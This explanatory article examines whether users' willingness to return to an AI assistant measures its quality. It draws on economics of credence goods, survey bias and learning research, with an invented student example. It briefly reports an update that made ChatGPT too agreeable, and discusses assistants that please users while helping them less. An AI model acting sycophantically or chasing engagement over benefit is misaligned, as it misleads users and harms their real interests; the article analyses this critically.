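# Willingness to return as a measure of AI assistant quality

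## What people report when they say they would use an assistant again

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Two inexpensive ways for companies to judge whether a new version is better than the old one are to ask people whether they would use it again and to count how many do. Both measures are informative, since people seldom return to a tool that has plainly wasted their time. But people can also be keen to return to an assistant that has not benefited them, or stop using one that did exactly what they needed.

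People often confuse four quantities when they discuss willingness to return. Return intention is a user's stated willingness to use the same assistant again. Satisfaction is how good the user says an interaction was, usually straight after it. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set time, such as a day, a week or a month. Benefit is how much better or worse things went for the user than they would have without the assistant or with another version of it. A company can measure return intention and satisfaction by asking users, and retention by counting how many come back. Benefit is much harder to measure because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen.

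Suppose a student, Lena, has ten calculus problems due on a Friday in October. She pastes them into an assistant, gets ten correct solutions and copies them out in twenty minutes. When the app asks for feedback, she gives the conversation five stars and says she would "certainly" use the assistant again. She returns the next week with ten more problems, so the company counts her in its one-week retention. In June she scores 55 on the exam, but she would have scored 65 if she had worked through the problems herself. She answered the company honestly, but in October she had no way of seeing how copying the solutions would affect her exam mark. Economists call a service a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using it.

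Suppose instead that the assistant offers Lena hints and leaves her to finish each problem. The homework takes three hours. She gives the assistant two stars and says she would rather not use it again, but she comes back the next week because it is eleven at night and she is stuck on problem four. After a month she can do the problems alone and stops opening the app, and the company's retention figure falls. She scores 72. Lena is invented, and it would take evidence to show how many real students resemble her, but both stories are internally consistent.

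### The wording of the question

Return questions differ in what they ask people to imagine. In the Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon launched in 2016 for university teams building conversational voice programs ("socialbots"), users rated each conversation from one to five stars by answering "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) used these ratings to capture the user's experience of a conversation, and according to *Conversational AI* (2018), users also helped choose the finalists. A later analysis of Alexa conversations, *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), used the same rating to approximate customer satisfaction, so one star rating has been used to measure two of the four quantities.

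Other wordings are narrower or broader. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the model "for similar questions in the future", which limits the answer to one kind of request. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) used a five-point scale to measure students' agreement with "I would like to continue using AI for challenges". Because this item doesn't specify an assistant, it measures something slightly broader than return intention.

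The student survey asked about satisfaction separately. Among its 56 AI users, the wish to continue was higher than satisfaction in every area of life. For academic work, the wish to continue averaged 4.38 and satisfaction 3.88. For stress, loneliness and homesickness, the averages were 4.00 and 3.55, although only 11 students had used AI for these. The paper's explanation is that students continue because they feel they need to or have no alternative at hand. That is plausible, but the items also differ in wording, and "I would like to continue" may be easier to agree with than "I am satisfied". The students' ratings of how useful the answers were lay closer to their wish to continue.

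Businesses often ask about recommending instead of returning. Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, proposed the Net Promoter Score in 2003, and Reichheld, Darnell and Burns, in *Net Promoter 3.0*, write that thousands of companies now put the question to their customers. It asks how likely the customer is to recommend the company to a friend or colleague, from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, people who answer 0 to 6 as detractors, and

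Net Promoter Score = % promoters − % detractors.

If 50 of 100 customers are promoters and 20 are detractors, the score is 30. The cut-offs discard a lot of information. A company whose customers all answer 0 gets the same score, −100, as one whose customers all answer 6, but if every customer moves from 8 to 9, the score rises from 0 to 100. A recommendation is also a judgement about somebody else's needs, so Lena, in her hint-giving month, might well recommend the assistant to a more patient friend.

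Bain & Company has argued that the share of net promoters is a more accurate measure than customer retention. Independent tests have been less favorable. In *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) asked American adults Reichheld's question and several rewordings of it in five surveys between 2006 and 2015, then compared the answers with the revenue of 30 companies. The score did not reliably predict growth, regardless of how they calculated the score or growth, though with only 53 observations they could easily have missed a modest relationship. Asking people how many times they had already recommended the company did slightly better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Linking Customer Loyalty to Growth* describes the link between the score and what customers later did as modest at best.

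### Saying and doing

Psychologists call the difference between what people say they will do and what they then do the intention–behaviour gap. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour over 422 studies, which is large by the standards of psychology. Squaring the correlation gives 0.28, so intentions account for a little over a quarter of the variation in what people did. In experiments where researchers changed people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changed by only 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). A company that works to raise its return-intention score could therefore see a large rise in the score but little change in how many people actually return.

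The mismatches are mostly cases of people not doing what they intended to do. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while a median of only 7% of people with no such intention acted anyway. For behaviour like this, a "no" is better evidence of what someone will do than a "yes".

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI assistants. Opening an app takes less effort than going for a run, and people act on their intentions more often when the act is easy. Sheeran and Webb explain that some experience with a behaviour makes people's intentions more stable and more predictive, but after a great deal of experience people act in response to cues and their intentions predict less. If someone opens an assistant every morning out of habit, even a "no" may be a poor guide to whether they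 will return. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022) adds that strong intentions are more stable and more predictive, but one question at the end of a chat cannot show whether the answer would be the same a week later.

There is little direct evidence on whether people use AI tools as they say they will, because most studies measure only intention. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, acknowledges that its main survey has this limitation. In its smaller first phase, developers' stated intentions matched their use reasonably well. However, all the respondents to the main survey were already active users, and people can presumably predict whether they will continue using a tool more easily than whether they will start.

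AVA is a research assistant that answers policy questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied its use by policy and development professionals in 116 countries between May and August 2025. According to the logs, 73.4% of users had only one session. Yet 72% of the 100 people who answered a pop-up survey in the app said they were satisfied and would recommend AVA to a colleague, and 89% of 118 users surveyed towards the end of the study said they would recommend it.

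The 73.4% and the 72% describe different groups, so they don't show that most of AVA's satisfied users never returned. The 73.4% covers everyone in the logs. The 72% covers 100 people who answered a pop-up in the app, which frequent visitors had more chances to see. Both percentages would be possible whether those 100 were nearly all returning users or nearly all one-time visitors. The 73.4% is also not quite a retention figure, because retention gives every user the same amount of time to return. AVA opened to the public on 4 August and the study window closed on 31 August, so people who arrived later had less time to come back. Karnatak and colleagues consider AVA's return rate comparable to, or better than, the benchmarks for productivity apps.

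### Who gets asked

People who have stopped using a product seldom answer surveys about it. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant and 700 leave within a week, 140 of them satisfied. Of the 300 who stay, 270 are satisfied. A survey of current users would show 90% satisfaction, but only 41% of everyone who tried the assistant was satisfied. If a bad update then drove away the 30 dissatisfied users who had stayed, reported satisfaction would rise to 100%.

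Surveys of AI users overrepresent engaged users to varying degrees. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, recruited people through technology forums and professional networks, and 79.5% of those who described their habits used AI chat daily or almost daily. Among those who finished the questionnaire, 81% were daily users, compared with 29% of those who gave up partway. In the AVA study, 243 of the 2,212 people offered access completed the final survey, and Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that these were probably the more engaged ones.

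The bias does not necessarily raise a product's ratings. In the Alexa Prize, people who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice gave it an average of 2.8 stars, compared with 3 from all users. Researchers can also survey people who stop using a product if they contact them before they leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed them again later. Of the 439 who completed the follow-up, 108 had stopped using it. Those who used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to have stayed, so a survey of only the remaining users would have over-represented them.

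### Benefit, and comparing two versions

Counting who comes back measures what people do rather than what they say they would do, but it does not measure whether they benefit. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), undergraduates who ran into unintended or inconsistent answers kept using ChatGPT for longer. One student tried one variation of the code after another through 141 turns of errors, and a retention figure would count that persistence as a success. Part of this pattern may arise because people who stay longer run into more errors.

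For one person and one outcome, such as an exam mark, benefit can be written as

benefit = outcome with the assistant − outcome without it.

Lena sits the exam only once, so only one of the two outcomes ever happens. What should count as the outcome is also debatable. A person may be better off by feeling better, getting what they want, or doing better on some outside measure such as health or marks. Lena's solved homework gave her a free evening, which she wanted and enjoyed, but it lowered her exam score by ten points.

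Researchers usually get around the missing outcome by comparing groups. If chance alone decides who gets the assistant, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference beyond what luck would produce comes from the assistant. Karnatak and colleagues randomly gave 80% of registrants access to AVA and put the rest on a waiting list. In the final survey, 76% of AVA users agreed that it had improved the quality of their work, but people with access reported no more time saved through AI tools than people on the waiting list. Users who returned for several sessions reported saving roughly two to three hours more a week than one-time users, but they had chosen to return and may have had work that suited AVA better.

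The lack of a difference is weaker evidence against AVA than it seems, because 80% of the people without AVA had used some other AI service in the week before the final survey, compared with 24% of those using AVA. The trial therefore mostly compared AVA with ChatGPT and its rivals, and provides little evidence of how AVA compares with having no assistant. Response rates were also uneven, at 11% in the access group and 22% on the waiting list. Any claim of benefit depends on what people would use instead, which for most users today is another assistant.

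When a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results, it is running an A/B test. To compare results on different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the SD:

effect size = (average for A − average for B) / SD.

In the Alexa Prize, the average rating rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the finals, and ratings had an SD of 1.5, so the rise was 0.40 / 1.5, or about 0.27 SD. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average later conversation would beat about 61% of the earlier ones. (This was a change over time and not an A/B test, though Amazon did connect each user to a socialbot at random, which makes comparisons between socialbots fair.)

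Suppose the company behind Lena's assistant tests its two versions on a few thousand students. On a seven-point return question, the solution-giving version averages 6.1 and the hint-giving version 5.2, with an SD of 1.5, so the solution-giving version scores 0.6 SD higher. On the exam, its users average 58 and users of the hint-giving version average 64, with an SD of 12, so its users score 0.5 SD lower. The company has the return figures by the end of the week, but the exam marks arrive months later and belong to the school. The company will therefore probably use return intention as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that matters but is hard to measure.

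The company might even check the proxy and find that it looks sound. Within each group, the students keenest to return could also have the best marks, perhaps because diligent students like anything that helps them study. But that correlation reflects differences between students, and the company is choosing between versions, where relying on the proxy leads it to the wrong one. It therefore needs to know when users would rather return to a version that helps them less.

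## Why repeat use normally signals quality, and what the inference assumes

Lena's case is unusual, because repeat purchases normally signal quality. A bakery that sells stale bread, for example, loses its regulars within a week or two. Economists call the general argument for trusting this kind of behaviour revealed preference, an idea that goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. If people could have chosen something else and chose this, they probably preferred it, and because they know their own circumstances better than an observer does, their preference is good evidence of what serves them. Repeated choices are better evidence than first ones, because a new user of an assistant has only advertising and friends' opinions to go on, while someone opening it for the fortieth time has already used it thirty-nine times.

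### What a seller loses by cheating

Repeat purchase also gives sellers a reason to keep quality up. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, isolated this reason by assuming away all the others. In their model, no court enforces promises, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers cannot tell before paying whether a product is better than some minimum. A seller can therefore sell a cheap version at the price of a good one, but only once, because buyers tell each other what they got and nobody pays that seller the higher price again.

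Even the loss of every future customer may not be enough of a threat. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, an honest seller earns nothing on future sales and so gives up nothing by losing them. Honesty pays only when the price includes a margin. Let H be the profit an honest seller makes each period, C the profit from one period of cheating and r the interest rate per period. The seller stays honest if

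C / H < (1 + r) / r.

The period is the time between purchases. For a product that people buy once a year, with interest at 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit. For a product they use every day, at the same yearly interest rate, cheating would have to bring in about 7,300 times the honest daily profit, because buyers catch the seller after one day. By this reasoning, people should be able to trust an assistant they use daily more than most things they buy. (Free users bring in no margin, so what a company risks with them is the hope of later subscriptions or advertising.)

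Repeat use can signal quality even when customers judge quality imperfectly after using a product. Rogerson (1983) modelled such markets in *Reputation and Product Quality* and found that high-quality firms still had more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in more new ones.

An experiment also supports the link between quality and repeat use. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis changed eBay's search ranking so that some buyers saw more results from sellers with good records. According to Chicago Booth, those buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again. Better quality therefore caused people to return, which a correlation alone could not have established. But Nosko and Tadelis graded sellers by how often their customers left positive feedback, so the experiment concerns faults that buyers notice.

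OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) applies similar reasoning to an assistant. The company says it tracks how many people return each day, week or month, and treats their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It argues that people ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long term, so its goals are aligned with theirs. It also says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked".

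A company can track whether users return and still welcome shorter visits, since someone can spend two minutes in the app and open it every morning. OpenAI also does not treat return as sufficient. In the same statement, it concedes that an update earlier in the year made the model too agreeable, and says it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

### What has to be true of the user

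A return visit shows that an assistant helped only if the user could see the benefit before deciding whether to come back. The user also has to be free to leave, and returning has to fit aims they would endorse on reflection. Someone who keeps opening an app they want to quit does not meet this last condition.

Klein and Leffler's buyers meet the conditions about seeing the benefit by assumption, since they all learn the true quality after one period. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied the temptation to cut quality and profit before buyers catch on. To remove it, good products must sell for more than they cost to make:

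premium = r × (cost of the good version − cost of the minimum version).

If the good version costs $10 to make, the minimum version costs $4 and the interest rate per period is 5%, the premium is 30 cents. An earlier version of the paper, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), covers buyers who are slower or less observant. If quality takes n periods to show, the premium is roughly n times as large. If buyers have only a chance d of noticing the true quality in any period, r in the formula becomes r / d. With a one-in-ten chance, the premium rises from 30 cents to $3, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

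A delay need not do much harm to the seller's incentives. Lena uses her assistant weekly and sits her exam about 35 weeks later, but interest over a week is only about 0.1%, so the premium is still small when multiplied by 35. If the company expected her to work out in June how the assistant had affected her mark, it would still have reason to serve her well in October. The larger problem is that she may never work it out, because she sees her mark of 55 but not the 65 she would otherwise have got.

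Delay distorts the measurement more. When a company compares two versions after a week, the return figures can reflect only what users noticed in that week, not what they learn later.

### What users can judge about an answer

How much a user can see depends on the kind of quality. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), Nelson restates a distinction from his 1970 work between search qualities, which buyers can check by inspection before they buy, and experience qualities, which they discover only after buying. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. For experience qualities, Nelson regards the decision whether to buy again as consumers' main control over the market.

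Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which normal use does not reveal. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the organ was diseased, and patients can't easily check that. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that customers can see whether a problem remains, but once it is gone they can't tell whether they got the right treatment or an unnecessarily expensive one. A car that needed a small adjustment runs just as well with a new engine. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Differences in health could explain part of that gap, but it is what one would expect if informed patients were harder to overtreat.

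Users can judge some qualities of an assistant's answer by using it, but not others. Code is mostly an experience good, because a programmer can paste in a function, run it and usually see within a minute whether it works. An assistant that writes broken code should therefore lose programmers. But a function that works may still contain a security hole, which stays invisible until somebody exploits it.

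A medical explanation is mostly a credence good. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks ChatGPT to explain lab results and then goes to the doctor with better questions. The user can tell immediately whether the explanation was clear and comforting, but lacks the knowledge to judge whether it was correct. The doctor can supply some of that knowledge. A user who felt reassured and stayed at home doesn't get this check, so a wrong answer may be harder to catch if it is also soothing.

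Advice on a quarrel is harder still to judge. Suppose an assistant tells a man that his sister owes him an apology. He demands one, and she stops speaking to him for a year. He can't know how she would have responded to a gentler message, and even an expert who had heard only his side couldn't say with much confidence. He may also take her silence as proof that the assistant was right about her.

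Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested whether reputation and competition protect buyers in markets of this sort. Their 936 participants, all students, played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive service but did not know which. The seller knew, and chose which service to provide and which price to charge. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points for the round. In some markets buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, in some they could choose among several sellers, and in some they could do both. When no rule stopped sellers from providing too little or charging too much, the averages were as follows.

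| Market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment: buyers who needed the expensive service and got the cheap one | Buyers' points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 45% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 0.94 |

Buyers traded almost twice as often when they could both recognize sellers and choose among them, but they earned no more. Ranking the four markets by how often buyers came back would have put the market with both features first, even though buyers would have done better by staying out of all four. Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% of cases to 62%, but a rule requiring sellers to provide a service good enough to solve the problem helped buyers far more. With that rule and neither reputation nor competition, buyers traded 82% of the time and earned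 2.12 points a round, so trade and benefit rose together.

The buyers did respond to what they could see. In the basic markets without that rule, 57% of buyers who had received an adequate service traded again in the next round, compared with 32% of those who had received an inadequate one. Buyers learned slowly, partly because those who needed the cheap service could not be undertreated and so learned nothing about the seller's honesty. Real markets may do somewhat better, because players in this game knew when it would end and so had less reason to protect a reputation in the last rounds.

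Buyers might also be able to rely on knowing what the seller is trying to achieve. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) adds generative AI to a similar market and derives what standard theory predicts. The market's predicted total income is 12 points if experts care only about money and no rule binds them, and 24 if buyers can observe that the experts care about efficiency. The higher figure assumes that buyers really can observe the experts' aims, and a company's published statement of its aims gives users much less to go on.

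### When a worse version brings more people back

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much visibility matters. Suppose a company compares a new version of its assistant with the old one and puts every change on the same scale:

change in return = change in immediate appeal + v × change in benefit.

Immediate appeal is whatever users notice and like at once, such as speed, a warm tone or a finished answer. The visibility of the benefit, v, is how much of the benefit users see before deciding whether to return, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

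Suppose the new version raises appeal by 0.5 and lowers benefit by 0.8, and v is the weight of benefit in the decision to return. At v = 0.3, which might suit personal advice, return changes by 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.26, so more people come back even though the new version helps them less. At v = 0.8, which might suit code, return changes by 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.14, and the drop correctly warns the company. Return falls when v is above 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

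If half the users want advice and half want code, average return rises by 0.06. The company sees a small improvement and releases a version that makes both groups worse off by 0.8. Reporting the two groups separately would at least have shown that the programmers were leaving.

Even with full visibility (v = 1), return can rise while benefit falls, because appeal counts separately in this model. For example, return rises if appeal rises by 0.5 and benefit falls by 0.4. These users can see what they are giving up, so whether returning is a mistake depends on whether they would accept the trade on reflection. A user who knowingly gives up a little accuracy for a much faster answer may be choosing sensibly.

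### Staying because leaving is hard

Users can also return because of switching costs, the economists' term for the money or effort it takes to leave. An assistant that has stored months of details about a user's job, family and writing style gives that user a reason to stay even when a rival is better. Suppose someone gets $20 worth of help a month from their present assistant and would get $25 worth from a rival, but would pay $30 to avoid explaining everything again. The extra $5 a month would make up for that chore after six months. If they think only about this month, they stay, and the company counts them as retained.

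Stored memory may keep users because it improves the answers, which is a real benefit, or because it makes switching to another assistant more trouble. Letting users take their stored details to a rival could help separate these effects. Their current assistant would be as useful as before, so any fall in retention would suggest that some users had stayed only to avoid the trouble of moving.

Habit can have a similar effect, since people who open an app automatically may not be comparing it with anything. Others have no choice. An office worker whose employer has licensed only one assistant will keep using it however well it works, so by Klein and Leffler's argument, its maker has little reason to please that worker, as opposed to whoever signs the contract.

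The model includes these costs as a further term. If the new version also makes leaving hard enough to add 0.3 to return, the value at v = 0.8 rises from −0.14 to +0.16, and the correct warning disappears. Costs that are the same for both versions largely cancel out of an A/B test. But the costs of leaving distort comparisons between companies and tests of features, such as memory, that themselves make leaving harder.

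### The problem that does not come back

Return rates can also make a good assistant look bad. Suppose a man's printer drops off his home network once a month. One assistant tells him to restart it, which works for a month. Another shows him how to give the printer a fixed address, which solves the problem permanently. Over a year, he would visit the first assistant twelve times and count as a retained user every month. He would visit the second once and count as a lost user, along with people who left because its answers were useless.

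Return intention is a better guide than retention here. The man would probably say yes if asked whether he would use the second assistant again, because he can imagine something else breaking. The wording matters, though. If asked how likely he is to use it again "for similar questions", he may truthfully give a low answer, because he expects no more trouble with the printer.

For a general-purpose assistant, the error is probably modest. People keep having new problems, and someone who got help fixing a printer may come back for help with a tax form. OpenAI expects this pattern, saying that people who get real help will want ChatGPT to do more for them. The error is larger for an assistant with one job, such as contesting a parking fine or helping someone stop smoking, because the best outcome is that the customer never needs it again.

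The incentive to provide quality is also weaker in such cases. Klein and Leffler point out that quality is cheaper to assure for goods that people replace often, because the next purchase comes sooner. A permanent fix never needs replacing, so the company that sells it gets few later purchases from the same person and must rely on that person recommending it or returning with a different problem.

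## Effort mistaken for failure: evidence from learning

Users' impressions of a benefit can be misleading as well as incomplete. People often judge how much they are learning by how smoothly the work goes, but some of the most effective ways to study make the work go slowly and badly. A student may therefore drop a method because it feels like a failure, even though it works better than its replacement.

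### Why practice that goes well can teach less

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for a condition that makes studying feel harder and lowers performance at the time but improves later memory. The best-studied examples are spacing out practice, mixing different kinds of problems, and testing oneself.

Spacing practice means doing the same number of problems over more days. Chen (2021) traces the finding that this helps learning to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who described it in 1885. If Lena does nine chain-rule problems on Monday, the last few go quickly. If she does three on Monday, three on Thursday and three the week after, she forgets part of the method each time and has to work it out again. Hartwig and Rohrer (2025), in *Students' Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies*, list several possible reasons why spacing helps, including fresh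 attention, time for memories to settle and practice at recalling earlier lessons, but researchers have not agreed on a single explanation.

Mixing problem types, or interleaving, makes students work out which method each problem needs. In a blocked schedule, such as a page of ten Pythagoras problems, a pupil knows the method before reading the question and can repeat whatever worked on the previous one. An exam gives no such hint. In a meta-analysis cited by Macaluso, Beuford and Fraundorf (2022) in *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent*, mixing had an average advantage of 0.42 SD over blocking.

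Self-testing, or retrieval practice, means trying to recall something instead of rereading it. In experiments that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students who reread a text did better on a test five minutes later, but students who had tested themselves did better after two days and after a week.

In each case, the easier kind of practice comes with help that will be gone later. The material is fresh, the method is on the line above or the answer is on the page. People's performance during practice reflects both that help and what they have learned, and they can't easily tell the two apart. Even taking a test may not correct their impression of which practice worked better. When Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork taught people to recognize painters' styles in 2008, 78% did better on the painters they had studied in mixed order. Even after the test, only 22% thought they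 had.

### How effort turns into a choice

Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, proposed the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis, which holds that learners who feel a method takes effort read the effort as a sign of poor learning, and so don't choose the method for future study. A simpler rival account is that people dislike mental effort and avoid it, even when they know it would help them learn.

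Both accounts predict that learners will choose the easier method. Finding out that they have mistaken effort for failure might lead some learners to switch, but it would tell nothing new to learners who are avoiding effort and already know what they are giving up.

To separate the accounts, the researchers had each person try an easier and a harder method, rate both for effort and learning, and then pick one for future study. In Study 1, people learned to tell bird families apart from photographs, seeing one family at a time or all of them mixed. In the other studies, they read science texts and reviewed 15 facts from each by rereading the facts or filling in a missing word from memory.

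| Study | Participants | Easier method | Harder method | Chose the easier | Chose the harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 adults, online | One bird family at a time | Families mixed | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 89 adults, online | Rereading | Filling in blanks | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 80 undergraduates, tested two days later | Rereading | Filling in blanks | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 57 undergraduates, who gave no ratings | Rereading | Filling in blanks | 77% | 23% |

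In all three studies that measured effort, people rated the harder method as more effortful. In Study 3, students gave filling in blanks an average of 3.24 for effort on a six-point scale and rereading 2.48. They also felt they had learned much less from filling in blanks than from rereading (2.55 against 3.52). In Studies 1 and 2, the differences in felt learning were small enough to be due to chance.

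The main evidence comes from differences between people. Those who found the harder method especially effortful tended to feel they had learned less from it, and those who felt they had learned less were less likely to choose it. Once the researchers accounted for felt learning, the effort ratings given straight after each method had no detectable further link to choice. The misinterpreted-effort hypothesis predicts this pattern. If people were simply avoiding effort, their effort ratings should have predicted their choices regardless of how much they felt they had learned.

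The rival account also has some support. When people compared the two methods at the end of the session, effort predicted choice directly in Studies 1 and 2, as well as through how much people felt they had learned. In Study 3, 68% of students said they chose their method because it was better for learning, and 19% mentioned ease. Among those who chose rereading, 29% mentioned ease, and others may have had the same reason but given a more respectable one.

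These studies did not vary effort at random, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People may have found the blanks tiring because they were learning little from them, and been right to avoid them. The researchers therefore adjusted for how many blanks people filled in correctly. In Study 2, effort still predicted felt learning much more strongly than accuracy did. In Study 3, the two predicted it about equally well, so those students were judging their learning by real evidence of progress as well as by how hard the work felt.

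Study 4 tested whether rating the methods had itself created the preference for rereading. That seems unlikely, because most people still chose rereading when they weren't asked for ratings. However, the comparison is with Study 2, whose participants were online adults rather than undergraduates.

Study 3 also tested memory. Students chose their own method for the last text, and two days later those who had filled in blanks recalled 7.95 of the 15 facts, while those who had reread recalled 6.40, a difference of 0.55 SD. But students with better memories may have been more willing to test themselves, so the difference may not be due to the method. For the first two texts, the researchers assigned each student a method for each text. Students recalled slightly more after rereading (8.31 facts) than after filling in blanks (7.69), though chance could explain the gap.

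Students who felt that rereading taught them more may therefore have been right about these texts. They filled in only 54% of the blanks correctly, and earlier research suggests that self-testing without feedback may not help people who get fewer than half right. The four studies are better evidence of how people choose a study method than of whether that choice is a mistake.

Macaluso and colleagues' follow-up gives better evidence that choosing the blocked schedule can be a mistake. They repeated the bird task with 328 students and then with 377, and about 77% chose the blocked schedule each time. The second group also took a longer test. They identified 60% of the birds they had studied in mixed order and 55% of those they had studied in blocks. The gap is small (0.18 SD), but even the students who chose blocks did no better with them, scoring 55% on the blocked birds and 58% on the mixed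 ones.

The follow-up also asked how familiar each schedule felt. Students who found mixing less familiar felt they had learned less from it, and so were less likely to choose it. This link was weaker in the second group. Most courses teach one topic at a time, and students may take that as a sign that this method works. An assistant that teaches in an unusual way could lose users for the same reason.

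Schoolchildren both misjudge which practice helps them and dislike effort. Hartwig and Rohrer gave 174 seventh-grade pupils in Florida pairs of imaginary math assignments and asked which would prepare them better for a test a month later, and which they would like more. Only 22% thought the more mixed assignment would prepare them better, and 72% preferred the mostly blocked one. When the choice was between four problems and eight, 69% recognized that eight would help more, but more than half still preferred four. Explaining the benefits of practice would do little to change the preferences of pupils who already know about them.

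### Physics students who preferred the lecture

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports the classroom experiment closest to a test of return intention. The researchers randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two consecutive classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, and the other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids.

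Both classes used the same handouts, slides and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solution. Each class ended with a short survey, followed by a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

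Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their feeling of learning 0.56 SD lower. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class scored higher than about 68% of students in the lecture but gave a lower rating than about 71% of them.

The feeling-of-learning score combined four questions, which asked students how much they enjoyed the class, how much they felt they had learned, how effective the instructor was, and whether they wished all their physics courses were taught this way. The last is the nearest classroom equivalent of return intention, because it asks people who have just tried something whether they want more of it. Students favored the lecture on all four questions, so a university that chose its teaching methods by the last one would have chosen the method that taught less.

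The question measures a bigger commitment than return intention, since some students who would not want every physics course taught through active learning might happily attend another active class. However, students answered it before the test, much as users usually rate a chat with an assistant before they find out whether the advice worked.

In the model from the previous section, v was the share of the benefit that users see, and it ranged from 0 to 1. For these students v would be negative, because felt learning fell as real learning rose. If v were −0.5 and immediate appeal didn't change, an improvement of 0.8 in benefit would lower return by 0.4, and a larger improvement would drive away more people.

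Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about working in groups, so dislike of classmates probably doesn't explain the result.

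Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students mistook a smooth explanation for their own understanding. Students who rated the instructor as effective reported more learning, and once the analysis accounted for that rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately, which fits the idea that beginners have the least evidence of their learning besides how the class feels.

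The experiment measured learning only at the end of each class, so it doesn't show how much students remembered by the final exam. It also covered just one session of each kind. A much larger survey at another university, reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (Park, Harlow and colleagues, 2021), found a similar difference in felt learning over whole courses. It included 4,257 students in 25 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. In lecture-based classes, 77% felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in active ones. The students were not randomly assigned to classes, and the survey did not test what they had learned.

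### Medical students who preferred the active class

A similar experiment with medical students found no such conflict. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024), 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston learned about high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms, with one topic assigned at random to a lecture and the other to an active session. Both formats used the same slides and patient cases. Students scored 0.27 SD higher after the active session, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 SD higher. They preferred the active session on all four questions, including whether they wished all their courses were taught that way.

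Boedeker and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Harvard's because of the students' stage of training or the subject. Their students had completed at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. They had also done team-based learning in their first year, which made the format less strange. And a patient's case may be more interesting to a future doctor than a fluids problem is to an introductory physics student.

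The medical students' active sessions also seem to have been much less demanding than the Harvard students'. The medical students discussed each multiple-choice question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, while the Harvard students struggled through physics problems they did not at first know how to solve. If effort causes the misjudgement, a format that adds little effort should cause little of it. But neither trial varied effort, experience and subject separately, so the results do not show which mattered most.

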